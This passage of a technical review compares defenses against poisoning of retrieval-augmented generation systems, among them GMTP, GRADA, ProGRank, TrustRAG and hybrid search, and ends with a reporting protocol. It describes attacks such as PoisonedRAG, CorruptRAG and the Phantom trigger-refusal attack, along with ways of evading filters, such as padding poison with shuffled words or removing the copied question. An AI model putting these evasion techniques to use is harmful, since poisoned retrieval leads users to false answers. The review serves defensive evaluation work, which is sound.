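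GMTP reduced clean retrieval quality by 7% on Natural Questions, 14% on HotpotQA and 25% on MS MARCO. These losses seem too large for the false-positive rate of about 5% that Kim and colleagues report. Most MS MARCO queries have one relevant passage, and rejecting other passages can only raise its rank. If the filter had rejected relevant passages at the same 5% rate as the rest, nDCG could have fallen by only about 5%. GMTP must therefore reject relevant passages several times as often as other clean ones, unless Kim and colleagues measured the quality loss and the false-positive rate on different passages.

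Kim and colleagues note that relevant passages can contain rare but important words. In the passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron", the name is probably both important to the match and very hard to guess when hidden. In an average false-positive rate, such a passage has the same weight as each of nine irrelevant neighbors, although it may be the only one the user needed.

In GMTP's main results for DPR, Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, the defense seems to improve clean nDCG on Natural Questions from 0.418 to 0.478, but the baseline is probably wrong. The same 0.418 appears for the two attacks that add "iPhone" to every query, where GMTP scores 0.389. Adding the word lowers Contriever's undefended score from 0.488 to 0.444, so it probably changes DPR's score too. The Contriever figures are therefore a better guide to how GMTP affects retrieval quality.

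An attacker could also get more poisoned passages past GMTP by optimizing fewer tokens in each. When Kim and colleagues optimized only one token per PoisonedRAG passage instead of 30, the undefended retriever returned 282 of the 1,000 poisoned passages on Natural Questions, down from 773. But GMTP removed only half of the 282, leaving about 140, whereas it removed essentially all of the 773. Kim and colleagues didn't test false passages written without any optimization, but they expect that GMTP may struggle with them.

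Other filters reject far more clean text. Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented several and measured the share of clean passages they rejected, averaged over four collections:

| Filter | Clean passages rejected |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.3% |
| RAGuard (the version in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*) | 9.8% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage only | 24.4% |
| Contradiction filter, which keeps the largest set of passages that agree | 42.0% |

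RAGuard compares the perplexity of a passage's two halves and checks for unusual similarity to the query. It missed 19.1% of PoisonedRAG's released Natural Questions passages. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the copied question from the front of each passage, it missed 76.3%, and the retriever still returned 93% of the altered passages. The filter might thus remove roughly a tenth of clean passages while missing about three-quarters of slightly altered poisoned ones.

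### Reranking by resemblance between passages

Five poisoned passages written for one query often resemble each other, so an operator might try to limit repetition in the results. Sung and colleagues tested this with maximal marginal relevance, a standard method that builds the list one passage at a time. After taking the most relevant candidate, it repeatedly picks the one with the highest value of

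0.7 × (relevance to the query) − 0.3 × (similarity to the closest passage already chosen)

Target exposure stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91.0% on NFCorpus. This method always picks the most relevant candidate first, so if that candidate is a poisoned passage, the hit rate can't fall for that query. nDCG@10 under attack rose from 0.183 to 0.234 on SciFact, probably because evidence replaced some of the repeated poisoned passages.

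Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, do nearly the opposite and reward passages for resembling others. They reason that genuine passages on a subject have much in common, while a poisoned passage resembles the query more than it resembles them. GRADA retrieves ten candidates where the system needs five and links each pair i, j with a weight:

w_ij = max(sim(i, j) − α × [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0)

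The term with α is a penalty for resembling the query. GRADA then updates each passage's score s_i repeatedly, in the manner of Google's PageRank:

s_i = 0.15/10 + 0.85 × (sum over j of s_j × w_ij / (sum of all j's weights))

Each passage divides its score among the passages it resembles, so those with many close relatives finish high. The system keeps the top five.

Zheng and colleagues added one poisoned passage for each of 100 questions per dataset. The table gives percentages for GPT-3.5-Turbo. "Clean" is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one when there is no poison, and "attack" is the answer-level success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack.

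| Reranker | NQ: clean | NQ: attack | HotpotQA: clean | HotpotQA: attack | MS MARCO: clean | MS MARCO: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 55.7 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 76.0 | 46.5 |
| BGE-reranker (ordinary) | 64.7 | 46.5 | 68.0 | 56.6 | 78.3 | 34.0 |
| GRADA, no query penalty | 64.7 | 13.5 | 57.3 | 45.0 | 75.0 | 16.5 |
| GRADA, α = 0.4 | 62.0 | 3.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 75.3 | 8.5 |

The ordinary reranker left the poisoned passage in the top five for 98% to 100% of questions, compared with 13% to 19% for GRADA with the penalty. The ordinary reranker's result is expected, since it is trained to reward relevance to the query.

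GRADA appears to lose no points on Natural Questions and very few on MS MARCO. But part of its gain on Natural Questions may come from choosing from ten candidates, which also helped the ordinary reranker. An operator who already reranks ten candidates would lose about three points each on Natural Questions and MS MARCO by switching to GRADA, and 18 on HotpotQA.

Zheng and colleagues found the loss on HotpotQA with all five language models they tried. Compared with no reranking, it ranged from 10 points for GPT-4o to 28 for Llama 3.1 70B. HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one passage. For example, one asks whether Random House Tower and 888 7th Avenue are both used for real estate. The passages about the two buildings may not resemble each other much, and the query penalty also applies to a passage that names a building in the question.

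GRADA also relies on poison being in the minority. When half of the retrieved candidates were poisoned, GRADA removed only 38% of the poison with the penalty applied. Passages written to promote the same false answer tend to be very similar, so they raise each other's scores just as genuine ones do.

### Reranking by stability

ProGRank tests whether a passage's match with the query depends on a few fragile features. HotFlip poison may lose much of its similarity when one or two optimized tokens disappear, while a genuine passage usually has other words on the same subject. The method has five steps:

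1. Perturb each query–passage pair 20 times by hiding random tokens in the passage, switching off random parts of the encoder, or both.
2. Each time, calculate the gradient of the similarity score with respect to a small fixed set of the retriever's parameters. Call the gradient in run r g_r and the average over all runs ḡ.
3. Measure how well the gradients agree. Consistency is ‖ḡ‖ / √(average of ‖g_r‖²), which is 1 if they are all the same and lower if they differ. The penalty is −log(consistency).
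4. Measure how far the gradients stray from their average. Each run has a stability score c_r = exp(−4 × ‖g_r − ḡ‖ / ‖ḡ‖). ProGRank takes a value c near the bottom of these scores and calculates −log(c)/c, which it compresses so that the penalty can never exceed 6.
5. Subtract the two penalties from the similarity score, after multiplying them by a "gate" meant to concentrate the effect on high-ranking passages.

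The gate is 1/(1 + e^−(s − μ)), where s is the passage's similarity and μ is a high value among the candidates' similarities. It is meant to be near 1 for top candidates and near 0 for the rest. But ProGRank uses cosine similarity, so s and μ are usually close, and the gate stays between 0.43 and 0.57 for any passage within 0.3 of μ. Nearly every passage therefore gets about half of its penalty.

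An invented example with four runs, where each gradient is treated as a single number, shows what this can do to clean results. All three passages are 0.3 above μ.

| Gradients | Consistency | Penalties before gate | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.998 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 1.3, 0.7, 1.3, 0.7 | 0.958 | 2.44 | 1.40 |
| 3, 0, 3, 0 | 0.707 | 6.19 | 3.55 |

The last passage behaves like fragile poison and drops far down the list. The middle one varies only moderately but still loses 1.09 more than the first, which is more than the difference between a cosine of 0 and a perfect match. If genuine passages differ this much in stability, ProGRank will rank them mainly by stability and only slightly by relevance.

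The published results against attacks are strong. *ProGRank* tested three attacks on each dataset, in small candidate pools. When a language model judged the answers, the average attack success rate fell from 91.2% to 0% on HotpotQA, from 75.6% to 0% on Natural Questions and from 89.1% to 0% on MS MARCO. By string matching, the defended rates were 1.1%, 0% and 3.3%. They stayed below 5% against attacks adapted to evade ProGRank.

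Some of the published spreads raise doubts about how many questions lie behind these figures. For a yes-or-no result, the standard deviation depends only on the share p and the number of questions n:

√(p(1 − p) × n/(n − 1))

If ten questions are marked right or wrong and 40% are right, the sample standard deviation is 0.516. ProGRank reports exactly this spread for three of its nine scores for correct answers under attack. Two more scores also match ten questions, although the experiments set aside 80 per dataset for this test. If some of the attack success rates also come from ten questions, a reported rate of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

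The results on clean collections are much less favorable:

| Dataset and measure | No defense | ProGRank |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, F1 | 0.440 ± 0.026 | 0.304 ± 0.009 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 0.175 ± 0.035 | 0.225 ± 0.106 |
| MS MARCO, ROUGE-L | 0.235 ± 0.017 | 0.202 ± 0.101 |

F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. The HotpotQA score fell by 31%, far more than the spreads. The changes on MS MARCO and Natural Questions are too small to interpret given the spread.

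All three measures score the language model's answers, and *ProGRank* reports no clean nDCG or recall. The model can answer correctly even when retrieval gets worse, because it may already know the fact or find it in an unlabeled passage. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 12% to 24% of questions correctly with no passages at all. Kim and colleagues measured both clean nDCG and the share of correct answers for GMTP on Contriever. On HotpotQA, nDCG fell by 14% while correct answers rose from 42.0% to 44.5%. On MS MARCO, nDCG fell by 25% and correct answers by 16%, from 71.0% to 59.5%. ProGRank's retrieval losses could therefore be larger than its answer scores suggest.

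### Combining keyword and vector search

Many search systems already combine BM25 with a dense retriever, and this may make poisoning harder. A passage optimized only for its vector can lack the query's words. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested the idea on 67,941 documents from a security question-and-answer site. After scaling both scores to run from 0 to 1 for each query, the system ranked documents by

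α × (vector score) + (1 − α) × (BM25 score)

The attack adds two documents that have to be retrieved together. For the attack to succeed overall, they also have to stay out of the results for most harmless queries.

| Attack and system | Both documents retrieved | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized for vectors, against vector search | 38% | 6% |
| Optimized for vectors, against the hybrid | 0% | 0% |
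| Optimized for vectors and keywords, against the hybrid | 100% | 20–44% |

The hybrid stopped all 50 attacks of the original kind at every weight tested, from α = 0.3 to 0.7. Thornton concludes that it still makes attacks much harder when the attacker targets both scores, comparing the joint attack's 20–44% with the original attack's 38%. But the 38% counts retrieval alone, and the original attack's overall success was only 6%. On either measure, the joint attack did better against the hybrid than the original did against vector search. The comparison is slightly unfair to the hybrid, since the joint attack ran on a sample of only 2,000 documents, where there was less competition. An attacker who knows the query may not need optimization, since copying the query was enough to beat Sung and colleagues' hybrid on SciFact.

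Thornton says that he didn't measure clean quality. *The Fusion Tax* (Chauhan and Agarwal, 2026) supplies some of the missing evidence by comparing hybrid and dense retrieval on seven BEIR datasets without poison. With BGE-small as the dense retriever, a weighted sum that favored the vector score beat dense retrieval alone on average on every dataset, but it ranked relevant documents worse on 8% to 21% of queries. Average recall@10 held up, so the damage was mostly to the order of the top ten. Reciprocal rank fusion, a popular alternative that combines ranks rather than scores, beat dense retrieval only where BM25 was about as good as dense retrieval.

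A hybrid with the right weights may therefore be a rare defense that doesn't reduce clean quality on average. The evidence seems to favor an α of 0.7, although Thornton recommends 0.5 or less, which gives BM25 at least half the weight. At 0.7, the hybrid also stopped every vector-only attack and held the joint attack to 20%, compared with 36% at 0.5 and 44% at 0.3. This setting is also closer to the vector-heavy weighting that worked best for Chauhan and Agarwal.

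## Can the trade-offs reported in different papers be compared?

Phantom is an attack that makes a RAG system refuse to answer any query containing a trigger word. On Natural Questions with no defense, Zheng and colleagues found that it succeeded for about 89% of questions, Kim and colleagues found 24%, and Zhang and colleagues found 0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to using cosine similarity, because the attack worked far better once they switched to the dot product. A defense that stopped Phantom completely would therefore lower its success rate by about 89, 24 or 0 percentage points, depending on the test.

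### Seven evaluations side by side

The table sets out how researchers tested the main defenses. Where the clean measure includes a number, that number is k.

| Defense | Passages searched | Test queries | Retriever | Poison | Clean measure | Settings shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap filter, Sung and colleagues | SciFact, 5,183; NFCorpus, 3,633 | 300; 323 | Hybrid of BM25 and LSA | 5 per query, copying all or part of it | nDCG@10 | Curve, six thresholds |
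| RAGPart and RAGMask, Pathmanathan and colleagues | Natural Questions, 2.7 million; FiQA, 57,638 | 512 sampled | Four dense retrievers | 3 per query: HotFlip, copied query, fluent rewrite | Queries with a relevant result | Curves, on FiQA |
| GMTP, Kim and colleagues | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO; 2.7 to 8.8 million | 200 each | DPR, Contriever, ColBERT | 5 per query, or 5 in all for trigger attacks | nDCG@10; correct answers | Curve for the threshold |
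| GRADA, Zheng and colleagues | The same three datasets; reranks the top 10 | 100 each | Contriever | 1 per question, four attacks | Exact answers from top 5 | One point for each of three versions |
| *ProGRank* | The same three datasets; 50 clean passages per query | 80 each | Contriever, DPR, BGE | PoisonedRAG with 5 per query, and two other attacks | F1, exact match or ROUGE-L from top 5 | One point |
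| RAGuard, the layered defense | 1,000 records from Natural Questions | 33 to 190 open to attack | MiniLM | At most 1 in any result list, rewritten from a genuine passage | Recall@5, MRR | One point |
| Hybrid search, Thornton | 67,941 security documents | 50 attacks | Vectors plus BM25 | 2 documents that must appear together | None | Several weights, attacks only |

No two rows are similar enough to compare directly. The closest are GMTP (Kim and colleagues) and GRADA (Zheng and colleagues), which were both tested on the same three datasets with a version of Contriever and the HotFlip form of PoisonedRAG. But Kim and colleagues added five poisoned passages per question and returned ten results, while Zheng and colleagues added one and returned five. They also measured clean quality differently. Kim and colleagues used nDCG@10 and had a language model mark the answers, while Zheng and colleagues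 counted only exact matches.

Comparisons within a row are sound. RAGPart and RAGMask, for example, faced the same queries, poison and index.

The RAGuard in the table, which ProGRank's developers re-ran, is not the perplexity-based filter of the same name.

### One attack name, several kinds of poison

Many of these teams tested PoisonedRAG, but Kumar and Sahaym found that this often doesn't make their results comparable. The code released with PoisonedRAG puts the target question in front of each false text before adding it to the collection, but the released archive holds only the false texts, which almost never contain the question. Teams that load the archive directly therefore test different poison from teams that run the code.

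Of the 21 defense evaluations they surveyed, eight definitely used poison containing the question. Five used poison that stood out in some other way, such as a fragment repeated up to ten times. In one of those five, the poisoned texts had 119 to 162 words and the clean ones exactly 100, so word count alone separated them almost perfectly. Two used neither kind, and the published material on the other six isn't enough to tell.

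The copied question can affect even a defense that never looks for it. TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages and discards groups that are suspiciously alike. Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code on the top five results for 100 questions:

| Poison | Poisoned passages in the top 5 | Share TrustRAG removed | Poisoned passages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the question in front | 4.79 | 99% | 0.05 |
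| False text alone | 2.40 | 85% | 0.36 |

The attack that got fewer passages retrieved had more of them remain after removal. TrustRAG's 99% removal rate is also less impressive given that it left the language model with no passages for 84 of the 100 questions.

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, also tested poison without the copied question. Their defense screens documents, reranks them by trust and compares answers from three language models. They found that adaptive attacks exposed basic limits, and the layers can fail together when they rely on the same retrieved evidence. Kumar and Sahaym note that a similar test of TrustRAG led to the opposite verdict. Each test removed only one telltale feature of the poison, so neither could show whether the defense relied on a different one.

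The model that writes the false texts matters as well. Zhang and colleagues used the released PoisonedRAG code on Natural Questions and got an answer attack success of 62%, compared with 97% in the original. The original experiments used PaLM 2, which is no longer available. When they varied the writer and kept GPT-4o-mini as the model answering the questions, they got these results:

| Model that wrote the false texts | Share of the top 5 that was poison | Answer attack success |
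|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93% | 84% |

Passages written by stronger models were retrieved slightly less often but more often led the answering model to give the attacker's answer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attack costs about $10 per dataset with GPT-4o-mini, $96 with GPT-4.1 and $390 with GPT-4, and they used the cheapest for their main tests. Because the choice of writing model hardly affected retrieval here, poison hit rates are probably safer to compare across papers than answer attack success rates.

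### When rivals meet in one test

*ProGRank* tests GRADA, GMTP and RAGuard on the same candidates, with the same language models and scoring, and warns that its results may differ from the originals. It is therefore useful for checking whether published trade-offs hold in a different set-up. The table compares results against the PoisonedRAG attack, with string scores compared only to string scores and judge scores only to judge scores. The clean columns show the relative change in answer quality when the defense is on and there is no poison.

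| Defense and dataset | Attack success, original | Attack success, re-run | Clean change, original | Clean change, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADA, HotpotQA | 10.0% | 8.0% | −22% | −43% |
| GRADA, Natural Questions | 3.0% | 3.1% | +6% | −14% |
| GRADA, MS MARCO | 8.5% | 10.0% | −1% | +7% |
| GMTP, HotpotQA | 7.5% | 3.0% | +3% | −32% |
| GMTP, Natural Questions | 3.5% | 9.2% | −5% | −43% |
| GMTP, MS MARCO | 4.5% | 6.0% | −4% | +4% |

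(The originals are for GPT-3.5-Turbo with Contriever for GRADA, and Llama 2 with DPR for GMTP.)

The re-run found similar protection against poisoning. With a defense in place, every attack rate was within six points of the original, even though GRADA faced five poisoned passages per question in the re-run and only one in the original. However, the re-run did not reproduce the results on clean data. On HotpotQA, F1 fell from 0.440 without a defense to 0.251 with GRADA and 0.300 with GMTP, whereas GMTP's original test had shown no loss of correct answers on that dataset.

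The size of the candidate pool might explain both results for GRADA. The original version chose five passages from ten. If the re-run ranked the whole pool of 50 clean passages and five poisoned ones, the poisoned passages were a small minority, as GRADA requires. But GRADA would also have had many more chances to rank passages typical of the subject above the one that answers the question.

The clean scores for Natural Questions are too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The undefended score is 0.175 ± 0.035, which is what two runs scoring 0.15 and 0.20 would give. GRADA's 0.150 ± 0.070 fits runs of 0.10 and 0.20, GMTP's 0.100 ± 0.000 fits two runs of 0.10, and ProGRank's 0.225 ± 0.106 fits runs of 0.15 and 0.30. These inferred run scores are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests about 20 questions per run. If so, GMTP's 43% loss amounts to three fewer correct answers out of 40 across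 the two runs, and ProGRank's apparent gain amounts to two more.

RAGuard made the opposite trade-off from the others. It kept nearly all the clean F1 on HotpotQA (0.431) and matched the undefended score on the other two datasets, but PoisonedRAG still succeeded for 29% to 39% of questions. The original tests can't confirm or contradict this, because they used much weaker attacks. Those attacks succeeded at most about 10% of the time against an ordinary dense retriever with no filter. They almost never succeeded against BM25, which RAGuard's developers attribute to the poison exploiting how dense retrievers represent meaning.

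RAGuard's design may explain why it did worse in the re-run. Its filter generates an answer from all the retrieved passages, then again with each passage left out in turn. Removing a poisoned passage should change the answer if that passage alone is responsible for it, but when five passages support the same false answer, removing one leaves four that still support it. The original experiments put at most one poisoned passage in each result list, so they wouldn't have revealed this weakness.

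### Are rivals tuned as carefully?

Researchers have more reason to tune their own defense than the ones they compare it with. ProGRank's developers chose its settings using a separate fifth of the queries. If they left the other defenses at their published settings, the comparison favors ProGRank, because the best settings can depend on the retriever and dataset. For instance, GMTP's threshold has to be set using relevant passages from the collection GMTP will protect.

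GRADA shows how much one choice can matter. Zheng and colleagues tested three versions on HotpotQA, with GPT-3.5-Turbo answering:

| Version of GRADA | Clean exact match | PoisonedRAG success |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 64.3% | 59.0% |
| Compares passages by their vectors | 64.0% | 48.6% |
| Compares passages by shared words | 57.3% | 45.0% |
| Shared words, with a penalty for resembling the query | 50.0% | 10.0% |

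Researchers who re-ran GRADA using the vector version would conclude that it barely protects against poisoning but doesn't hurt retrieval quality, while those who used the last version would conclude that it is effective but lowers retrieval quality.

Still, poor tuning of the rival defenses doesn't seem to fully explain the re-run's results. Badly tuned defenses would often fail to stop attacks, but GRADA and GMTP stopped nearly all of them. ProGRank's F1 on HotpotQA was 0.304, about the same as GMTP's, so it had no advantage in clean quality there.

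Honest mistakes can also distort comparisons. Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented DRS, a defense that looks for passages whose vectors deviate in directions where clean vectors hardly vary. In an early draft, they estimated those directions from 199 clean documents, too few for vectors of 384 numbers. The defense blocked 98.5% of clean candidates on Natural Questions, compared with 15.4% after they corrected the fit. They disclosed the error, but a reader of the early draft would have thought DRS was unusable.

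### Shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark avoids many of these problems by fixing the questions, poison and scoring in advance. The largest so far is RAG Security Bench, in which Zhang and colleagues tested 13 attacks and seven defenses. They used five question-answering datasets and two expanded variants of each. For every target question, the medium variant adds five texts written by GPT-4o-mini that support the correct answer, and the large variant adds 30.

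These are the results on Natural Questions with no defense, five poisoned passages per question and k = 5:

| Attack | Poisoned passages in top 5: original | medium | large | Attack success: original | medium | large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, question copied | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 4.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 88% | 50% | 20% |

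Extra correct texts displace poisoned texts from the results and give the language model evidence against any that remain. The second effect seems to be strong. When Zhang and colleagues retrieved more passages from the expanded collections, the results included more poisoned texts, but most attacks were no more successful, because the results also included more correct texts.

The rewritten CorruptRAG attack held up best. Its passages mention the right answer but claim that newer information has replaced it with the false one. A model given such a passage alongside several correct texts may treat the correct texts as outdated.

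The expansions probably exaggerate the protection an ordinary collection would get. Zhang and colleagues put the target question in front of every added text, as PoisonedRAG does with its poisoned texts. If the retriever couldn't distinguish the two kinds and filled the top five at random from passages that start with the question, it would return an average of 2.5 poisoned texts from a pool of five correct and five poisoned, and 0.7 from a pool of 30 correct and five poisoned. The observed averages on Natural Questions were 2.4 and 1.0. So the benchmark mostly measures what happens when the defender copies the attacker's technique, which few operators could do without knowing the question in advance. An operator who also used the overlap filter would delete the added texts along with the poisoned ones.

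The defenses fared very differently. These results are for the original Natural Questions collection, and the last column is explained below.

| Defense | PoisonedRAG success | Rewritten CorruptRAG success | Correct answers under PoisonedRAG | Correct answers under Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 27% | 99% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% | 83% | 25% | 69% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 27% | 96% |
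| Vector-length filter | 61% | 89% | 27% | 96% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 39% | 98% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 39% | 95% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 43% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 68% | 82% |

The two filters did almost nothing, which makes sense because this poison is fluent and doesn't rely on long vectors. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which change how the language model handles the passages, helped a little. RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately and keeps the keywords that recur, helped more. TrustRAG was clearly the best at stopping attacks.

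All of these scores come from poisoned collections, but the Phantom column is close to a clean test. Phantom got no poison retrieved in the undefended system, so any drop in correct answers under a defense is mostly due to the defense itself. By this rough measure, correct answers fell by 17 points with TrustRAG and 15 with RobustRAG. These two defenses were the most effective against the attacks, and they also reduced correct answers the most, apart from paraphrasing, which may have let some poison in by changing the text that the retriever compares.

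Newer shared tests cover clean data more thoroughly. In their October 2026 test, Kumar and Sahaym ran every defense on the same retrieved passages from four collections and reported false alarms alongside misses. With the same thresholds throughout, TrustRAG's clustering stage rejected 1.4% of clean passages in a medical collection, 14.9% in Natural Questions and 66.5% in a financial collection. The test used only 40 questions per collection, but sampling error can't account for a gap this large. The result supports Thornton's argument that broad evaluations need to treat a collection's subject matter as a security variable in its own right.

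Their test can also compare defenses at the same false-positive rate. On Natural Questions, the perplexity filter missed all the PoisonedRAG passages, while RAGuard, which also uses perplexity, missed only 19%. But the filter rejected only 0.5% of clean passages, and RAGuard rejected 6.5%. When both were set to reject 5% of clean passages, the filter missed 81% of the poisoned ones and RAGuard missed 22%, so RAGuard still did better, but by a smaller margin.

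Dahal and Xiong have released software that applies their four-condition test to any defense and saves the result for every query. If researchers used it widely, later teams could compare their results with earlier ones query by query without rebuilding the old systems.

### Which comparisons hold up anyway?

Comparing changes within each paper removes some of the differences between set-ups. For example, if one team's language model is weak, it will be weak with the defense on and off. If defenses rank in the same order in several set-ups, that order is less likely to be an accident of any one set-up.

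RobustRAG and TrustRAG are good test cases because several outside teams have re-run them on Natural Questions. All values in the table are percentages, and the clean scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Re-run by | Poison per question, k | Attack success: no defense | RobustRAG | TrustRAG | Clean score: no defense | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
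| Zheng and colleagues | 1, 5 | 55.7 | 2.0 | – | 58.6 | 48.0 | – |
| Dahal and Xiong (judge) | 1, 5 | 42 | 20 | 7 | – | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5, 5 | 62 | 31 | 5 | 99 | 84 | 82 |
| Kim and colleagues | 5, 10 | 80 | 54 | 11.5 | 59.5 | 38.5 | 36.0 |

(The clean scores for Zhang and colleagues are from the failed Phantom attack.)

TrustRAG stopped more attacks than RobustRAG in all three tests that included both, and each defense lost at least ten points of clean accuracy in every test that measured it. These findings seem fairly reliable. The size of the loss is much less certain, since TrustRAG lost 17 points in one test and nearly 24 in another. This difference may partly arise because TrustRAG also uses information the language model learned in training. When TrustRAG discards every passage, a strong model may still answer correctly from that information, which a weaker model can't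 do.

Even the ranking of defenses depends on how researchers score answers. By string matching, Dahal and Xiong found the attacker's answer in 46 of TrustRAG's 100 responses and 42 of RobustRAG's, the reverse of the judge's ranking. The judge is probably more accurate, because TrustRAG's responses often mention the false answer in order to question it. On the 77 questions where the judge gave a clear verdict for both systems, TrustRAG's attack success rate was 14 points lower, with an interval from 4 to 24.

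Subtracting the undefended score doesn't remove every difference between set-ups, because a defence's effect can depend on the language model. When Zheng and colleagues tested RobustRAG on clean HotpotQA questions, it raised exact matches from 64.3% to 68.3% with GPT-3.5-Turbo but lowered them from 56.7% to 34.0% with Llama 3.1 8B.

The number of poisoned passages can have an equally large effect. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that flag unusual patterns in the retrieval scores. One detector caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used a single poisoned passage, but none of those that used five. Five poisoned passages filled most of the results, leaving little clean text for them to stand out against.

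Finally, different teams can get the same result because they all used the same poison. All four teams in the table used PoisonedRAG, whose passages for a given question are short and similar to each other, and TrustRAG looks for similar passages. On a medical collection, Kumar and Sahaym lengthened such passages with shuffled words from ordinary text, keeping the false claim intact. The share that TrustRAG's clustering stage missed rose from 0% to 83%, and the retriever still returned 96% of the poison. Repeating the earlier tests with the usual passages would not have revealed this weakness.

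### Choosing an operating point

An operator doesn't need to compare every published defense. The practical question is whether a particular setting would be better than no defense on the operator's own collection. Suppose attackers have poisoned a share p of all queries. Expected nDCG is then

(1 − p) × (clean nDCG) + p × (nDCG under attack)

For the overlap filter at its loosest threshold, with the full query copied into the poison, the figures from Sung and colleagues are:

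| Dataset | Clean, filter off | Attacked, filter off | Clean, filter on | Attacked, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.465 | 0.183 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| NFCorpus | 0.267 | 0.160 | 0.134 | 0.138 |

Without the filter, expected nDCG on SciFact is 0.465 − 0.282p. With the filter it is 0.440, so the filter improves expected nDCG only when p is above about 9%. On NFCorpus, the filter lowers nDCG with or without an attack.

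However, nDCG leaves out the harm of someone reading that three-week-old rice is safe to eat. To include that harm, let h be the cost of showing poison for one query, in units of nDCG. If h = 1, showing poison is as bad as replacing a perfect list with one that has nothing relevant in it. The quantity to maximize becomes

(1 − p) × (clean nDCG) + p × (nDCG under attack − h × poison hit rate)

The filter cuts the hit rate from 100% to 0% on SciFact and from 91% to 0% on NFCorpus. It pays when p is above these values:

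| Dataset | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 9% | 2% | 0.2% |
| NFCorpus | Never | 13% | 1.4% |

A value of h = 10 may be too low for a collection of medical advice, and h = 1 may be too high for film reviews. The choice of h can matter more than any difference between two defenses, and it can't be determined from a retrieval benchmark.

The same method can choose between thresholds. Suppose the attacker on SciFact copies only four words of the query, and h = 10. Going from no filter to the loose threshold of 0.95 costs 0.025 of clean nDCG and lowers the hit rate from 94% to 78%. Going on to the strict threshold of 0.40 costs another 0.358 and lowers the hit rate to 5%. Leaving aside the ranking of evidence on attacked queries, which matters little at such a high h, the best choice is:

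- no filter if p is below about 1.6%;
- the loose filter if p is between 1.6% and 4.9%;
- the strict filter if p is higher.

The strict filter leaves a clean nDCG of 0.082, so hardly anyone would use the system. An operator who expects that many attacks should look for another defense.

Kumar and Sahaym apply similar reasoning to single passages. If letting a poisoned passage through is ρ times as costly as blocking a clean one, and P is the probability that a passage is poisoned, then blocking is the cheaper choice when

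P ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with ρ = 20 it is about 5%. The rule needs accurate probabilities, but a detector's probabilities can become inaccurate when the poison changes. After the medical poison was lengthened, their own detector still ranked most poisoned passages as more suspicious than clean ones, with an AUC of 0.953. But its probabilities had shifted so far that it missed 98.6% of the poison at the threshold it was using.

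The value of p is the hardest part to estimate. Sung and colleagues stress that their conditions are not estimates of how often attacks happen. Attackers also choose their targets, so p might be near zero across a whole site but much higher for questions about a particular product or election. An operator could calculate the break-even point separately for the queries most worth attacking.

### A minimal reporting protocol

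The failures above suggest a few requirements for publishing a defense, in addition to the poison counts recommended earlier. Several overlap with six rules that Kumar and Sahaym propose.

1. **Measure clean and poisoned collections, with the defense off and on.** Report nDCG@10 even if the main result concerns answers, since a language model may still answer correctly from memory when retrieval gets worse.
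2. **Release the poisoned passages exactly as inserted, and name the model that wrote them.** "PoisonedRAG" alone could mean texts with or without the question, and an attack success of 62% or 84%.
3. **Show a trade-off curve.** If there is room for only one point per defense, set them all to the same false-positive rate.
4. **Include short queries and questions that need several passages.** The overlap filter looks cheap without NFCorpus, and GRADA looks free without HotpotQA.
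5. **Test with one poisoned passage per query and with enough to fill the results.** Some detectors and leave-one-out checks work only against the smaller number.
6. **Remove the feature that the defense looks for, then check that the retriever still returns the poison.** Poison that evades a filter but no longer reaches the results is not a successful attack.
7. **Reproduce a published result for each rival before changing the set-up.** Then tune the rival on the same queries as the new defense.
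8. **Give the number of queries behind every score, and release the results for each query.** Readers can then tell a loss of 43% from three wrong answers.
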